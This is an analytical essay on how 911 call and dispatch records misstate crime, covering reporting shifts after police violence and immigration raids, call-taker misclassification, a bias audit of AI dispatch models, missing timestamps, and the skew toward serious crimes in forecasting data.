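In *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, Zoorob (2020) reran the Jude analysis and found that the result depended on one outlier, the final week of data, 47 weeks after the story. One extreme value at either end of the data can bend an entire curve fitted with a squared term. Without that week, the same models showed no statistically significant effect on total calls or on calls about violent crime. Methods that gave less weight to distant weeks showed no decline in Black neighborhoods, in White neighborhoods or citywide. A simple plot also showed stable call numbers around the date of the story.

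Desmond and colleagues replied in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting* (2020). They dropped the outlier but argued that calls should have risen from January to March, because crime rises as the weather warms. Calls stayed roughly flat while recorded crime went up. After controlling for each week's average temperature, the researchers again found a significant decline, although calls returned to the expected level within a few months.

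The reply supports a smaller claim than the original study did. If the drop lasted a few months rather than a year, the figure of 22,200 calls is probably much too high. Even the shorter drop depends on a temperature control that the researchers added after Zoorob showed that their first model was fragile. Controlling for temperature is reasonable, but one event in one city isn't enough to determine which model is right.

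### Comparing calls with gunshots

Acoustic sensors provide a measure of crime that doesn't depend on 911 calls. *Community Engagement with Law Enforcement after High-profile Acts of Police Violence* (Ang, Bencsik and colleagues, 2024) compared 911 calls to the police with gunshots detected by sensors in 13 US cities during 2020. The data covered only neighborhoods with sensors and included 12.1 million calls and 55,523 shots. After a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd that May, calls per shot fell by more than half and stayed low for the rest of the year.

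The ratio of calls to gunshots can fall even if people are just as likely to report crime, because it compares calls about everything with one kind of crime. A drop is supposed to mean that people are calling less about the same amount of crime, on the assumption that calls and gunshots fall together when crime falls. Suppose an area has 10 gunshots and 1,000 calls a week, including 10 about gunfire. If gunfire doubles and residents report it at the same rate, there will be 20 gunshots and 1,010 calls. The ratio will drop from 100 to about 50.

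Something like this probably explains much of the result. In the weeks after the murder, detected shots more than doubled while calls fell by nearly 25 percent. The doubling alone would have halved the ratio of calls to shots, while the fall in calls alone would have cut it by a quarter. Dale Lehman made a related objection to an earlier, eight-city version of the study, in comments published in *Police violence reduces civilian cooperation and engagement with law enforcement*, a post on a statistics blog. He noted that both parts of the ratio were changing, that calls about "shots fired" had increased, and that without the data outsiders could not see which other kinds of call had declined.

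A closer comparison is between detected shots and calls about gunfire. The number of these calls per detected shot fell by 22 percent, according to Ang and colleagues. This ratio is still not strictly a reporting rate, because it can average about one call per shot, as it did here, even when many shots go unreported.

Even the 22 percent may be too high, because sensors sometimes mistake fireworks for gunfire, and fireworks were common in the summer of 2020. To address this, Ang and colleagues left out the Fourth of July. They also tried replacing detected shots with the number of people shot, which gave an even larger drop of about 75 percent. But that comparison again counted calls of every kind, so it doesn't show that the figure for gunfire calls is unaffected by fireworks.

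Some of their other checks are more helpful. They added automated burglar and bank alarms to the gunshots as a rough measure of property crime, and calls fell by about 31 percent relative to this broader count. They also tested whether the police had pulled back. Leaving out records that officers probably created themselves made little difference, and response times hardly changed in the three cities with data.

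The effect appears much smaller in the victimization survey. Ang and colleagues compared crimes from before and after the murder, using 8,287 incidents from 2020. The share that victims left unreported mainly because they distrusted the police rose by 1.6 percentage points, from an average of about 13 percent. The share unreported because the matter was private or minor did not change significantly. Victims or others report about a third of all crimes, so a drop of 1.6 points would lower the reporting rate by about 5 percent if nothing else changed.

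The survey covers the whole country, while the sensors are mostly in poorer neighborhoods with more Black and Hispanic residents, so reporting may have fallen more in the areas with sensors. But calls per shot fell by similar amounts in majority-White, majority-Black and majority-Hispanic neighborhoods, which makes this explanation for the difference less convincing.

Less publicized police killings seem to have smaller effects. Mikdash and Zaiour (2023), cited by Ang and colleagues, studied killings by Minneapolis police from 2009 to 2019. Detected gunfire rose by 3 to 6 percent on the blocks where the killings happened, while the number of calls did not change, so calls per shot fell slightly. Mikdash and Zaiour compared these blocks with others nearby and found no sign that police had become less active there. Total call volume alone is a poor guide to people's willingness to report crime,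 since other researchers found that it fell in Los Angeles and rose in New York after Floyd's murder.

Reporting probably falls after widely publicized police violence, and the case for this no longer depends on Milwaukee. A decline of between a few percent and 20% fits the evidence better than a decline of 50%. Even a decline of a few percent could distort a forecast if it is concentrated in a few neighborhoods, and the evidence on where it is concentrated is inconsistent.

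### Immigration enforcement

In 2009 Los Angeles police chief William Bratton wrote that immigrants' fear of contact with officers made the police less effective "every day". Other chiefs have voiced similar concerns. They are well placed to hear about such fears, but they can't tell from their departments' records how many victims didn't report crimes.

*Community Engagement and Public Safety* (Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst, 2024) measured this with the National Crime Victimization Survey. It studied Secure Communities, a federal program that began in 2008 and sent immigration authorities the fingerprints of everyone booked into a local jail. Counties joined at different times, largely because of limits on technology and resources, and the timing was unrelated to local crime rates. This let the researchers compare changes in counties that had joined with changes in counties that had not,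 separately for Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents.

Because the survey also covers unreported crimes, it can separate changes in crime from changes in reporting. The share of Hispanic residents who suffered a crime in a given month rose by 0.15 percentage points from 0.9 percent, or about 16 percent. The share of Hispanic victims who reported the crime fell by 9 points from 33 percent, or nearly 30 percent. Non-Hispanic residents' reporting rate and overall risk of crime did not change, although the risk rose for those living in areas with many Hispanic residents.

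These changes largely cancel out in police data. Gonçalves and colleagues found no change in the estimated number of reported crimes, as did earlier studies that used police records. But multiplying the team's separate estimates of crime and reporting gives a drop of about 15 percent in reported crime against Hispanic residents, so the changes may not cancel out exactly. Either way, a model trained on police records would have missed the increase in crime.

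Gonçalves and colleagues also argue that lower reporting caused the increase, because offenders were less likely to face arrest. They show that crime rose more in groups of counties where reporting fell more. They also find that the Hispanic share of arrests fell in 75 cities, which they take as a sign that the program's economic harm to Hispanic people did not drive the increase in crime. The arrest evidence is less persuasive, because arrests depend on reports. If Hispanic victims called less often and many of the offenders were also Hispanic, the Hispanic share of arrests could have fallen without any change in who committed crimes.

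The estimated size of this effect has also increased. The 2024 version implies that a 10 percent decline in reporting raises crime by about 5 percent, while the estimate in Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) is 7.9 percent. If either is roughly right, a fall in reporting harms a forecast in two ways, because crime rises and the police hear about less of it.

Relaxing immigration enforcement seems to make people report more crimes. In 2015 the federal government narrowed its focus to immigrants convicted of serious crimes. *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) uses Dallas police records that include the ethnicity of the person making the complaint. Hispanic residents reported 4 percent more crimes after the change, according to an earlier version of the paper.

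The records show who complained but not how many crimes occurred. The argument that reporting rose assumes there was no good reason for crime against Hispanic residents to rise just as their fear of deportation eased. This assumption seems plausible. If higher reporting also deters crime, as the Secure Communities study suggests, the reporting rate actually rose by more than 4 percent.

These results measure changes in reporting, so they don't imply that immigrants usually report crime less often. According to the Cato Institute (2025), from 2017 to 2023 people reported violent crimes against immigrants 15 percent more often than those against US-born victims.

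### Calls during the federal raids of 2025 and 2026

Newspapers have provided most of the evidence on calls during the recent raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that detains and deports immigrants. The *Los Angeles Times* analyzed police dispatch data in an article that the *Denver Gazette* carried as *After ICE raids surged this summer, calls to LAPD plummeted* (2025). The *Chicago Tribune* examined 911 data in *9-1-1 Calls in Chicago Drop with Boost in ICE Patrols* (2025), which the trade magazine Firehouse republished. Both papers compared calls with those in the same period a year earlier.

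| Place | Period in 2025 | Change in calls | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Two weeks after June 6 | −28% | Police left many less urgent calls unanswered during protests |
| Los Angeles | Later June and early July | about −5% | Calls had been declining slowly for years |
| Chicago | September 1 to October 27 | −14% | Violent crime was already falling |
| Little Village, Chicago | Roughly the same two months | more than −21% | Robberies in its police district were down by over half for the year |

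Neither paper had a separate measure of crime, so these figures can't show how far the reporting rate fell. The 28 percent drop in Los Angeles is especially hard to interpret because the data mostly count incidents to which the police sent a car. During the protests, the department held officers ready for the front lines and gave priority to serious crimes. A resident could have called about a loud party as before without the call appearing in the data.

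In Los Angeles, calls fell less in the nine police districts where most residents are Latino, which also doesn't fit a simple explanation based on fear. But domestic violence calls in those districts stayed low for weeks. This part of the data fits best with fear of deportation, since a victim may depend on a partner who could be deported because of a call. Citywide, domestic violence calls fell by 7 percent and family dispute calls by 16 percent, and only the family dispute calls later began to recover.

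The timing in Chicago is more suggestive. Calls were down 6 percent for the year up to October 27. If calls come at a fairly even pace, this implies a drop of about 4 percent before September, compared with 14 percent once the federal operation began. The count warrants some caution, because the *Tribune*'s total of about 100,000 calls for those ten months can't include every 911 call in a city as large as Chicago. Camden alone had about 67,000 in 2017.

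Calls from Little Village, a mostly Mexican American neighborhood, fell 21 percent, but serious crime also fell, so it is unclear whether residents became less likely to report crime. Homicides in the surrounding police district were down 45 percent for the year, and robberies and shootings had fallen by about half. Most calls don't concern serious violence, though, so fewer robberies and shootings would not by themselves account for the drop in calls.

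Officials' statements do little to resolve this. German Hurtado, an assistant chief in Los Angeles, said that people were "scared to be deported", and Chicago's police superintendent, Larry Snelling, urged victims to call regardless of their immigration status. Neither statement includes an estimate of how many crimes went unreported.

Raids can also increase the number of calls. Minneapolis had more 911 calls as federal agents arrived in December 2025, according to the *Sahan Journal*, a local news outlet. Some callers could not tell whether the masked people they were reporting were law enforcement. If a model uses total call volume as a sign of crime, these calls would make a neighborhood look more dangerous, even though its residents might be reporting fewer burglaries and assaults.

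Survey results suggest that many people in Minneapolis and neighboring St. Paul expect to call less. The U.S. Immigration Policy Center at the University of California, San Diego, surveyed 728 adults in Minneapolis and 662 in St. Paul between February 17 and March 6, 2026 (Wong, 2026). About 40 percent said they were less likely to seek help from law enforcement in the future, and nearly 60 percent said they were less likely to trust local police, according to KPBS's *ICE Minneapolis operation eroded trust, hurt local economy* (2026).

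An earlier survey, *The Impact of Interior Immigration Enforcement*, asked undocumented immigrants what they would do if local police worked with ICE. Those told that police were doing so were 43 percent less likely to say they would report a crime against themselves, and 61 percent less likely to say they would report one they witnessed.

People may not act as they predict, though. Desmond and colleagues cite a survey about burglary in which only 35 percent of Black respondents expected the police to take their complaint seriously, compared with 60 percent of White respondents. Yet 93 percent of Black respondents and 90 percent of White respondents said they would call. Neither distrust nor stated intention measures actual calls. The 40 percent figure for Minneapolis and St. Paul is also a share of people, so it doesn't mean that calls will fall by 40 percent.

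### Closer contact with police and new ways to report

Better relations with the police can inflate crime records. After a trial in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, researchers argued that closer contact between police and residents had raised reporting, an effect they called "crime reporting inflation". If so, a program that builds trust may appear to increase crime, and a forecast based on the records will predict more crime in the places where the program worked best.

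A control group can show that a program raised the number of recorded crimes, but not whether it raised crime or reporting. Suppose officers get to know residents on some streets but not on similar streets elsewhere, and each group of streets starts with 100 crimes, of which residents report 40. If recorded crime then rises to 48 on the program streets and stays at 40 on the others, the 48 records could come from 120 crimes reported at the old rate of 40 percent or from 100 crimes reported at 48 percent.

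Telling higher reporting apart from more crime requires a separate measure of crime, such as a survey of victims in both groups or data on crimes that the police would learn about anyway. Higher reporting is the more natural explanation, since it is hard to see why getting to know an officer would cause burglaries. Without such a measure, however, that is a judgment about plausibility, much like the one in the Dallas study.

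Reporting can also change even if people's opinions of the police stay the same. The Pacific Northwest city that Schaible and Hughes studied eliminated a major way of reporting non-emergencies. After such a change, some people will call 911 instead and others will give up, probably more often for a stolen package than for a stolen car. Recorded minor theft may then drop only because reporting it has become more trouble.

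Moving reports online can make dispatch records fall while crime reports rise. Suppose a city has 500 thefts a month and victims report 125 of them by phone. The city then opens a web form that creates a crime report but no dispatch record. Afterward, 80 victims phone and 90 use the form. If the police write a crime report for every theft reported by phone, dispatch records fall 36 percent, from 125 to 80, while crime reports rise 36 percent, from 125 to 170. A forecaster would see theft falling or rising depending on which database the model used, even though the number of thefts stayed the same.

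Changes of this kind are easier to detect than a loss of trust because the department knows when they happened and which crimes they affect. An analyst can check whether theft reports changed abruptly on that date while robbery reports, which victims would still make by phone, did not. Detection is harder when residents of some neighborhoods use a web form much more than others, since the change in reports will then vary by neighborhood and may look like a real shift in where thefts occur.

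## How accurately does the record describe what happened?

When a caller reports a burglary, the call-taker decides whether to enter it as one. The call-taker has seconds to choose one type from a list of a hundred or more, based on an incomplete account from someone who is often upset.

In the early 1990s some criminologists recommended calls as a measure of crime because callers describe events before any officer decides whether to write a report. Barbara Warner and Glenn Pierce argued in 1993 that once an analyst removes duplicate calls, the data are "biased only by citizens' willingness to report crimes". If they were right, a forecaster who knew the reporting rate could correct the data. Klinger tested this claim in *Investigating the Scope of Measurement Error in Calls-for-Service* (1997) and counted three kinds of error that arise after someone decides to call.

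A *false positive* is a call recorded as a crime when no crime took place. For example, a neighbor reports a burglar prying open a back window, and officers find the homeowner, who has locked himself out. A *false negative* is a call recorded as something other than a crime when a crime did take place, such as a "suspicious person" call about someone who is breaking into a house. A *misclassification* is a crime recorded as the wrong type. For example, a caller may say she was robbed when someone took her bag while she was looking away, which is theft.

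Some callers misunderstand the law or are too agitated to explain themselves, and some exaggerate to get a faster response. A record can also be accurate when the call-taker types it but outdated by the time the police arrive, for example if a domestic dispute has turned into an assault.

### What officers found when they arrived

Klinger's data came from the Police Services Study of 1977. Trained observers rode with officers from 24 police departments for 900 patrol shifts, 15 in each of 60 neighborhoods, and recorded 5,688 encounters between police and the public. They noted the type of problem when the officer first heard of it, on arrival, and at the end of the encounter. For encounters that began with a radio call, the first note shows what would have been in the dispatch record. Klinger compared this note with the last one for eight types of crime.

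This is a stricter test than comparing calls with crime reports, because it doesn't depend on whether the officer chose to write a report. The observers could still be wrong. If a fight was over and both parties denied it, an observer might have recorded no crime.

Radio calls led to 2,853 of the encounters, and dispatchers sent out 905 of those calls as one of the eight crimes. In 185 of the 905 (20 percent) there was no crime, and in another 65 (7 percent) there was a different crime. Of the 883 radio calls that did involve one of the eight crimes, dispatchers had sent out 165 (19 percent) as something other than a crime.

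The two totals, 905 and 883, differ by about 2 percent because the errors cancel out. Only 655 calls were dispatched as the crime that officers then found, so an analyst who compared just the totals would wrongly think the records were excellent.

Officers also learned of 288 crimes without a radio call, about one for every three shifts. They saw some themselves, and people reported others by flagging down a patrol car or walking into a station.

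| Crime | Radio calls sent out as this crime | Share of these with no crime | Radio calls that proved to be this crime | Share of these sent out as a non-crime | Found without a radio call | All encountered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | 163 | 30% | 198 | 40% | 84 | 282 |
| Sexual assault | 19 | 16% | 20 | 20% | 11 | 31 |
| Robbery | 25 | 12% | 25 | 8% | 7 | 32 |
| Burglary | 283 | 22% | 220 | 6% | 54 | 274 |
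| Vehicle theft | 34 | 21% | 27 | 0% | 19 | 46 |
| Other theft | 233 | 15% | 218 | 11% | 53 | 271 |
| Vandalism | 110 | 10% | 131 | 20% | 26 | 157 |
| Trespass | 38 | 37% | 44 | 39% | 34 | 78 |
| All eight | 905 | 20% | 883 | 19% | 288 | 1,171 |

Officers encountered 1,171 crimes in total, but the dispatch records would have shown 905, which is 266 (23 percent) fewer. Klinger's report gives the shortfall as 30 percent because it divides the 266 by the 905 recorded crimes. It gives 60 percent for assault, but the same calculation with its counts gives 73 percent. The records have 119 too few assaults, which is 42 percent of those encountered.

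Of the 283 burglary records, 198 were for actual burglaries and 85 were for a different crime or no crime at all. Another 76 burglaries had no burglary record. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the number of records was close to the true count of 274 burglaries. But a forecaster needs to know where burglaries happen, and there is no reason to expect the 85 mistaken records to come from the same blocks as the 76 missing burglaries.

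Even the 1,171 includes only crimes the police learned about, so the comparison leaves out crimes that nobody reported and no officer saw. If the police had learned of only half of all crimes, the 905 records would represent about 2,300 crimes.

Some of these results are probably out of date. People now phone the police about many things they would once have reported in person, so officers may learn of fewer crimes without a call. When they do, they can log the crime in the dispatch system as an officer-initiated record, so that it is missing only from datasets restricted to calls from the public. Errors within calls are less likely to have decreased, since callers are as confused and frightened as they were in 1977.

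One proposed remedy is to have officers radio back whether each crime call was genuine, and to correct the log accordingly. Oklahoma City did this, and two advocates of call data, Robert Bursik and Harold Grasmick, recommended it. Klinger objects that it brings back the officer's discretion, which researchers hoped to avoid by using calls. It also removes only false positives, so a log that already has too few assaults would have even fewer.

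### Do the errors differ between neighborhoods?

If every neighborhood had the same mix of errors, the ranking of neighborhoods would stay the same, just as it would with a uniform reporting rate. Klinger therefore calculated a net error for each of the 60 neighborhoods by subtracting false negatives from false positives. A positive number means that the records overcount crime. In a second version, he also subtracted the crimes that officers found without a call. He then compared both versions with a survey of about 200 residents in each neighborhood.

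The table shows the statistically significant correlations. A correlation of 1 or −1 would be a perfect relationship, and 0 would be none.

| Neighborhood characteristic | Net error, radio calls only | Net error, all encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of residents | 0.31 | not significant |
| Home ownership | 0.30 | not significant |
| Share of single-family homes | 0.26 | not significant |
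| Victimization rate | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Fear of crime | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Slower police response, as residents saw it | not significant | −0.28 |

The records tended to overcount crime in older, home-owning neighborhoods and undercount it where more residents had been victims. Neither error was significantly correlated with average income or with the share of residents who were white.

The mix of crimes could explain much of the pattern for radio calls. Calls overcounted burglaries and undercounted assaults, so a neighborhood of homeowners worried about burglars would tend to have too many crime records, while one with many fights would tend to have too few. If so, the pattern is less of a problem for a forecaster who models each crime separately. Klinger couldn't check this because only 526 of the 905 crime calls came from inside the study neighborhoods, or about nine per neighborhood,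 which is too few to divide by type.

The correlations for all encounters have a different weakness because they measure net error as a count rather than a rate. Suppose officers encounter 10 crimes in one neighborhood and 40 in another, and the records miss 20 percent in both. The net errors are −2 and −8, so they will correlate with victimization even though the records are equally complete in both neighborhoods and rank them correctly.

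Klinger describes the neighborhood results as tentative because 15 shifts amount to five days of one patrol car's work. The abstract of the journal version, *Measurement Error in Calls-For-Service as an Indicator of Crime* (Klinger and Bridges, 1997), is firmer, stating that the errors "varied systematically across space". Klinger's more cautious description seems better because there were so few calls in each neighborhood.

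### Half a million calls in Chandler, Arizona

Nobody appears to have repeated the 1977 observations on a similar scale, but dispatch systems now record a call's type both at the start and when the officer closes it, which allows a rougher comparison. In *Re-assessing measurement error in police calls for service* (2021), Simpson and Orosco, both former police dispatchers, used public data from 2013 to 2019 for Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. They started with about 1.06 million events and removed those that officers had initiated, that went straight to the fire department, or that someone had canceled. This left 515,155 events that began with a phone call. They sorted the city's 109 call types into 30 categories and checked whether each call's initial category matched its final one.

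The record matched what happened in 85 percent of calls. The share was 99 percent for alarms, 93 percent for traffic collisions, 65 percent for mental health calls, 58 percent for domestic disturbances and 51 percent for assaults.

For crimes, Simpson and Orosco also checked whether the calls whose category had not changed had a crime report of the same type. Multiplying the share of calls that kept their category by the share of those calls with a matching report gives a rough estimate of how many kept the same label from the phone to the report.

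| Initial category | Officer closed the call in the same category | Of those, crime report of the same type | Same label throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 80% | 73% | 58% |
| Robbery | 80% | 73% | 58% |
| Theft | 87% | 67% | 58% |
| Sex offense | 81% | 68% | 55% |
| Mischief | 85% | 63% | 54% |
| Drugs | 80% | 47% | 38% |
| Assault | 51% | 72% | 37% |

A forecaster who counts calls first labeled as burglaries is therefore using data in which about four calls in ten never produce a burglary report. Those labels weren't necessarily all wrong, since an officer may believe that a burglary took place and still not write a report, perhaps because there is nothing to investigate. Simpson and Orosco count such cases as inaccurate, but acknowledge that others may contest their definition.

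The 85 percent figure measures how often a call kept its original label, not whether the label was accurate. An alarm call usually stays an alarm call whether or not there was a burglar, so the 99 percent figure for alarms shows almost nothing about crime. Some officers may also leave a wrong label unchanged, which the study counts as agreement. Calls first labeled "suspicious circumstance" kept that label 87 percent of the time, which may mean only that nobody learned anything more.

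Calls about events in progress kept their category 93 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for other calls. Simpson and Orosco attribute the difference to callers being able to describe an event more clearly while they are watching it. But the in-progress group also includes alarms, which would raise its figure even if callers' descriptions were no clearer.

In 1977, 70 percent of burglary calls were correct, and in Chandler 80 percent kept their label. These figures don't show that labels have improved, because they measure different things. The observers in 1977 judged for themselves what had happened, while the officers in Chandler started from a label that someone else had chosen.

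The Chandler study also follows burglary calls forward to see what they became, but doesn't trace burglary reports back to how the calls began. Simpson and Orosco mention that many crime reports came from calls with no crime label, so false negatives clearly still occur, but they give no rate to compare with Klinger's 19 percent.

### How much depends on who answers

In July 2009 Henry Louis Gates Jr., a leading Black scholar at Harvard, came home to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and found his front door jammed. He and his driver pushed at it. Someone who was unsure what was going on called 911, and the dispatcher told officers that a possible break-in was in progress and that two suspects had barged into the house. An officer soon arrived and, after a heated exchange, arrested Gates for disorderly behavior.

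Gillooly (2020), in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public*, analyzed the recordings and found that the call-taker had turned the caller's uncertain account into a more definite one. Gillooly, who has worked as a call-taker, attributes this partly to training. Call-takers learn that sending too few officers to a dangerous incident is a far more serious mistake than sending too many to a minor one, so they tend to assume the worst. Several older studies cited in the article found that officers at some centers downgraded 20 to 40 percent of crime calls once they reached the scene.

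In *Lights and Sirens*, Gillooly (2022) ranked the 31 call-takers at a dispatch center in southeast Michigan by how cautious they were, meaning how often they coded calls as high priority, and found significant differences between them. The study used 20,764 calls about mental health crises and public assaults, and also tested whether those differences affected what happened later. Callers don't choose who answers, so over thousands of calls each call-taker should get a similar mix. If one codes far more calls as high priority than a colleague does, the difference probably comes from the call-taker.

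The study also found that call-takers' priority codes affect how officers code the same incidents. Suppose two call-takers each handle 100 similar calls about a man shouting in the street, and one codes 40 of them as high priority while the other codes 20. If officers judged each scene independently, they would code about the same number of incidents as high priority for both call-takers. But when the choice of call-taker led to a high-priority code, officers were about three times as likely as average to code the incident as high priority themselves. According to a summary by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), the increase was about 42 percentage points, and the effect was sixfold for mental health calls but only twofold for assaults.

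These estimates apply to calls that some call-takers would code as high priority and others would not, which excludes calls such as shootings. Some officers may have left the call-taker's code unchanged, in which case the result shows less about how they saw the scene. Either way, the officer's label partly depends on the call-taker's, so it isn't an independent check, and the 85 percent agreement in Chandler probably overstates how often the first label was right.

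Some evidence suggests that the call-taker's judgment affects how officers act, as well as whether they change the code. The dissertation *Personnel Economics in Policing* (2025), which also relied on the chance assignment of call-takers, found that police were 37.7 percent more likely to make an arrest when the call-taker had judged a call risky. Misdemeanor arrests from borderline calls were 14.9 percentage points less likely to end in a conviction, which suggests that some of the extra arrests were poor ones. The call-taker's judgment made almost no difference when the officer had more experience. Patrol officers say that what they hear from dispatch affects what they do on arrival, according to ASU News' *911 operators' role often undervalued, researchers find* (2025).

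Differences between call-takers make the labels noisier, but they don't bias a map of crime toward particular places if any call-taker may answer a call from any block. Cautious and relaxed call-takers will then affect every neighborhood about equally. The Council on Criminal Justice notes that the location of an incident did not predict which kind of call-taker handled it.

A bias that all call-takers share would be worse, particularly if it depends on who is involved in the incident. In *Coding Bias*, Pandey (2024) looked for such a bias in Columbus, Ohio, where call-takers choose from nearly 130 codes. The study, a preliminary draft, covers calls that might involve a gun. Pandey used a language model to convert the call-takers' written summaries into numbers that reflected their meaning, then sorted similar summaries into 275 groups. Within each group and police precinct, she compared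 the codes for calls about white people with those for calls about non-white or Hispanic people.

In domestic conflicts with a gun threat, the code "person with a gun" was 9.6 percentage points more likely if the person was not white (about 38 percent compared with 28 percent). The difference was 6.2 points in mental health crises with a gun threat, but only 1.5 points in other calls involving a gun threat.

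The main difficulty is that call-takers write the summaries. A caller's voice may convey danger that the summary leaves out, and if callers sound more alarmed about non-white people, the bias may come from callers rather than call-takers. Or call-takers may describe the same behavior as more threatening when the person is Black. Pandey's estimates would then be too low, because the summaries she compares would already contain the bias. In either case, a forecaster who treats "person with a gun" calls as a warning of shootings could see more warnings in some neighborhoods than in others with the same number of armed disputes.

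### Software that answers the phone

Some short-staffed centers have started giving part of this work to AI. In Lake County, Indiana, an AI call-taker named AVA has handled more than 35,000 calls, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls* (October 2026). *Colo. Police Department to Use AI Assistant for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports that police in Boulder, Colorado, have announced a similar system. The center that serves the Salt Lake Valley scheduled one to start on December 4, 2026, with human dispatchers still answering 911, according to KSL's *AI agent coming to Salt Lake County non-emergency line*.

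All three systems are for non-emergency lines, but people also use those lines to report crimes, such as a burglary they discover hours later. The software may therefore influence whether such a crime is recorded and what the record contains.

Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, tested how general-purpose language models would set priorities. They wrote 15 pairs of simulated 911 transcripts. In the pairs about race, one version described the suspect as a Black man and the other gave no race. In the pairs about religion, one version added Islamic dress or a Muslim name. In the pairs about gender, one version had a woman where the other had a man. Eleven models assigned each transcript one of five priority levels, from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (a rare, specialized emergency). With 30 repetitions in both English and Mandarin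 Chinese, this produced 19,800 answers. For each model, pair and language, the measure of bias was

Δ = average priority with the cue − average priority without it,

or, for gender, the average for the female version minus the average for the male one.

The cue hardly mattered when the transcript described violence in progress. The average absolute Δ was 0.015 of a level in those six pairs, compared with 0.207 in the nine pairs where the right priority was less obvious, such as those about loitering, an abandoned bag or a past theft. The low agreement on domestic disturbances in Chandler suggests that human labels are also least stable for vague calls.

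The direction of the bias was inconsistent. In English, a call about a man who left a bag in a subway station got a higher priority if the caller mentioned signs that he was Muslim (Δ = 0.385), but the same signs lowered the priority of a call about a man with a backpack loitering near a monument (−0.233). A call from someone being followed home at night got a lower priority if the follower was a Black man (−0.220), the opposite of what Pandey's results for human call-takers might suggest. A call about a drunk, aggressive man outside a bar got a slightly higher priority if he was Black (0.116). The average size of Δ also varied by model, from 0.033 for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 0.269 for DeepSeek V3.2.

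With only five pairs for each kind of cue, the averages depend heavily on which scenarios Guey and colleagues happened to write. The 30 repetitions also add less information than they seem to, because the researchers set the models to answer as consistently as possible and varied only the opening and closing phrases, of which there were ten pairs. The statistical tests therefore probably exaggerate how certain the results are. The audit measures whether a cue changed the priority, not which priority was correct. A center's own product might also behave differently from a general-purpose model with a short set of instructions.

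The audit is still useful for thinking about data, because automation would change the kind of error. Thirty-one call-takers have different habits, so their errors largely even out across a city. If a single model answered every call and gave a certain kind of report lower priority, it would do so everywhere and every time, and neighborhoods where that kind of report is common would look quieter than they are. The center could also change the model overnight, which would shift the records from that date with no change in crime.

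### Missing fields

Some records are incomplete. Simpson and Orosco dropped about 20,000 Chandler events, just under 4 percent of those remaining at that stage, because the initial or final call type was missing.

Chicago has a much larger gap, with no police arrival time in the data for three of every ten calls. Residents had made more than a million calls for service in 2026 by the time the Investigative Project on Race and Equity's *Chicago’s 911 system is missing critical data on police response times* came out that November. In 2021, the city promised to improve this information when it settled a lawsuit over slow responses.

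An arrival time may be blank because no officer came, because an officer came and nobody logged it, or for some other reason. Residents of neighborhoods that complain of being ignored want to know which, but they can't find out from the data.

Arrival times can affect a forecast even though it needs only the place, time and type of each incident, because analysts often use them to decide which calls to keep. Langton and colleagues, for example, left out Detroit calls with no recorded time on scene. In Chicago, that rule would discard about 30 percent of calls citywide and 40 percent in the 8th District, on the Southwest Side, where residents had made more than 73,000 calls. Missing timestamps alone would shrink the district's share of the city's calls by about a seventh. The 18th District, which includes the affluent Near North Side, also has one of the largest gaps in its arrival records,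 so an analyst couldn't fix the problem by adjusting only the poorer districts.

The mayor's office told the Investigative Project that a new dispatch system would be fully in place by the end of 2026. If it works, the share of calls with an arrival time will rise sharply, and an analyst who keeps only those calls will see a jump in recorded incidents in 2027, especially in the districts that had the most missing arrival times.

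## Why do high-priority categories dominate the data used for forecasting?

Violent crimes in progress account for about 1 percent of 911 calls in major cities, but forecasters mostly model serious crimes such as shootings, robbery and burglary. Each step between the crime and the training data increases the share of urgent incidents. People report serious crimes more often. Police send officers to urgent calls and handle many minor ones by phone or web form. Some callers exaggerate to get a faster response. Finally, the people who build datasets discard most of the remaining calls, which probably has the largest effect.

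### How reporting and definitions change the mix

The national victimization survey shows how much reporting alone matters. For each type of violent crime, Tapp and Coen estimate how many crimes occurred in 2024 and what share the police heard about. They estimate that the police heard about 73.4 percent of 642,150 robberies, or about 471,000.

| Type of crime | Crimes in 2024 | Police heard about | Share of crimes that occurred | Share of crimes police heard about | Same share, leaving out simple assault |
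|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rape and sexual assault | 560,890 | 132,000 | 8% | 4% | 9% |
| Robbery | 642,150 | 471,000 | 10% | 15% | 31% |
| Aggravated assault | 1,341,950 | 927,000 | 20% | 29% | 61% |
| Simple assault | 4,126,640 | 1,667,000 | 62% | 52% | – |

The three types of violence more serious than simple assault made up 38 percent of the violence that occurred and 48 percent of the violence the police heard about. Reporting therefore shifts the mix toward serious crime, but simple assault is still the majority of the violence police hear about.

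The shift could be smaller, because the 2024 reporting shares are noisy. With the 2023 figures, the serious types rise from 39 to 44 percent, and robbery's share falls slightly. The shift could also be larger. Truman and Tapp report that simple assault made up 65 percent of violent crime in 2024 under the survey's new questionnaire, and many of the additional assaults may have gone unreported.

Most violent crime statistics exclude simple assault by definition. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) counts only murder, rape, robbery and aggravated assault as violent crime. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (2026) also leaves simple assault out of its survey estimates, to match police data more closely. This removes about 1.7 million of the 3.2 million violent crimes that the police heard about in 2024, which changes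 the data much more than reporting does. Forecasting companies often make a similar choice. SoundThinking, for example, models aggravated assault but does not list simple assault among its crime types.

### How dispatch separates urgent calls from minor ones

Police departments also treat urgent and minor calls differently. *Understanding 911 Call Priorities*, from the City of Portland, Oregon, describes the city's current system. Priority 1 is for immediate danger to life, such as a shooting that has just happened. A burglary in progress gets Priority 3, and a noise complaint gets Priority 4. The lowest levels, 5 to 7, cover incidents that are already over, such as a car stolen overnight or a package theft that the owner discovers later.

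Police may take a long time to respond to low-priority calls, and an officer may follow up by phone instead of coming. Residents can also report some thefts, car break-ins, vandalism and fraud online if the crime is over, nobody is in danger and the suspect is unknown. These incidents tend to have a less detailed dispatch record, or none, so a dataset of calls that officers attended will miss many of them.

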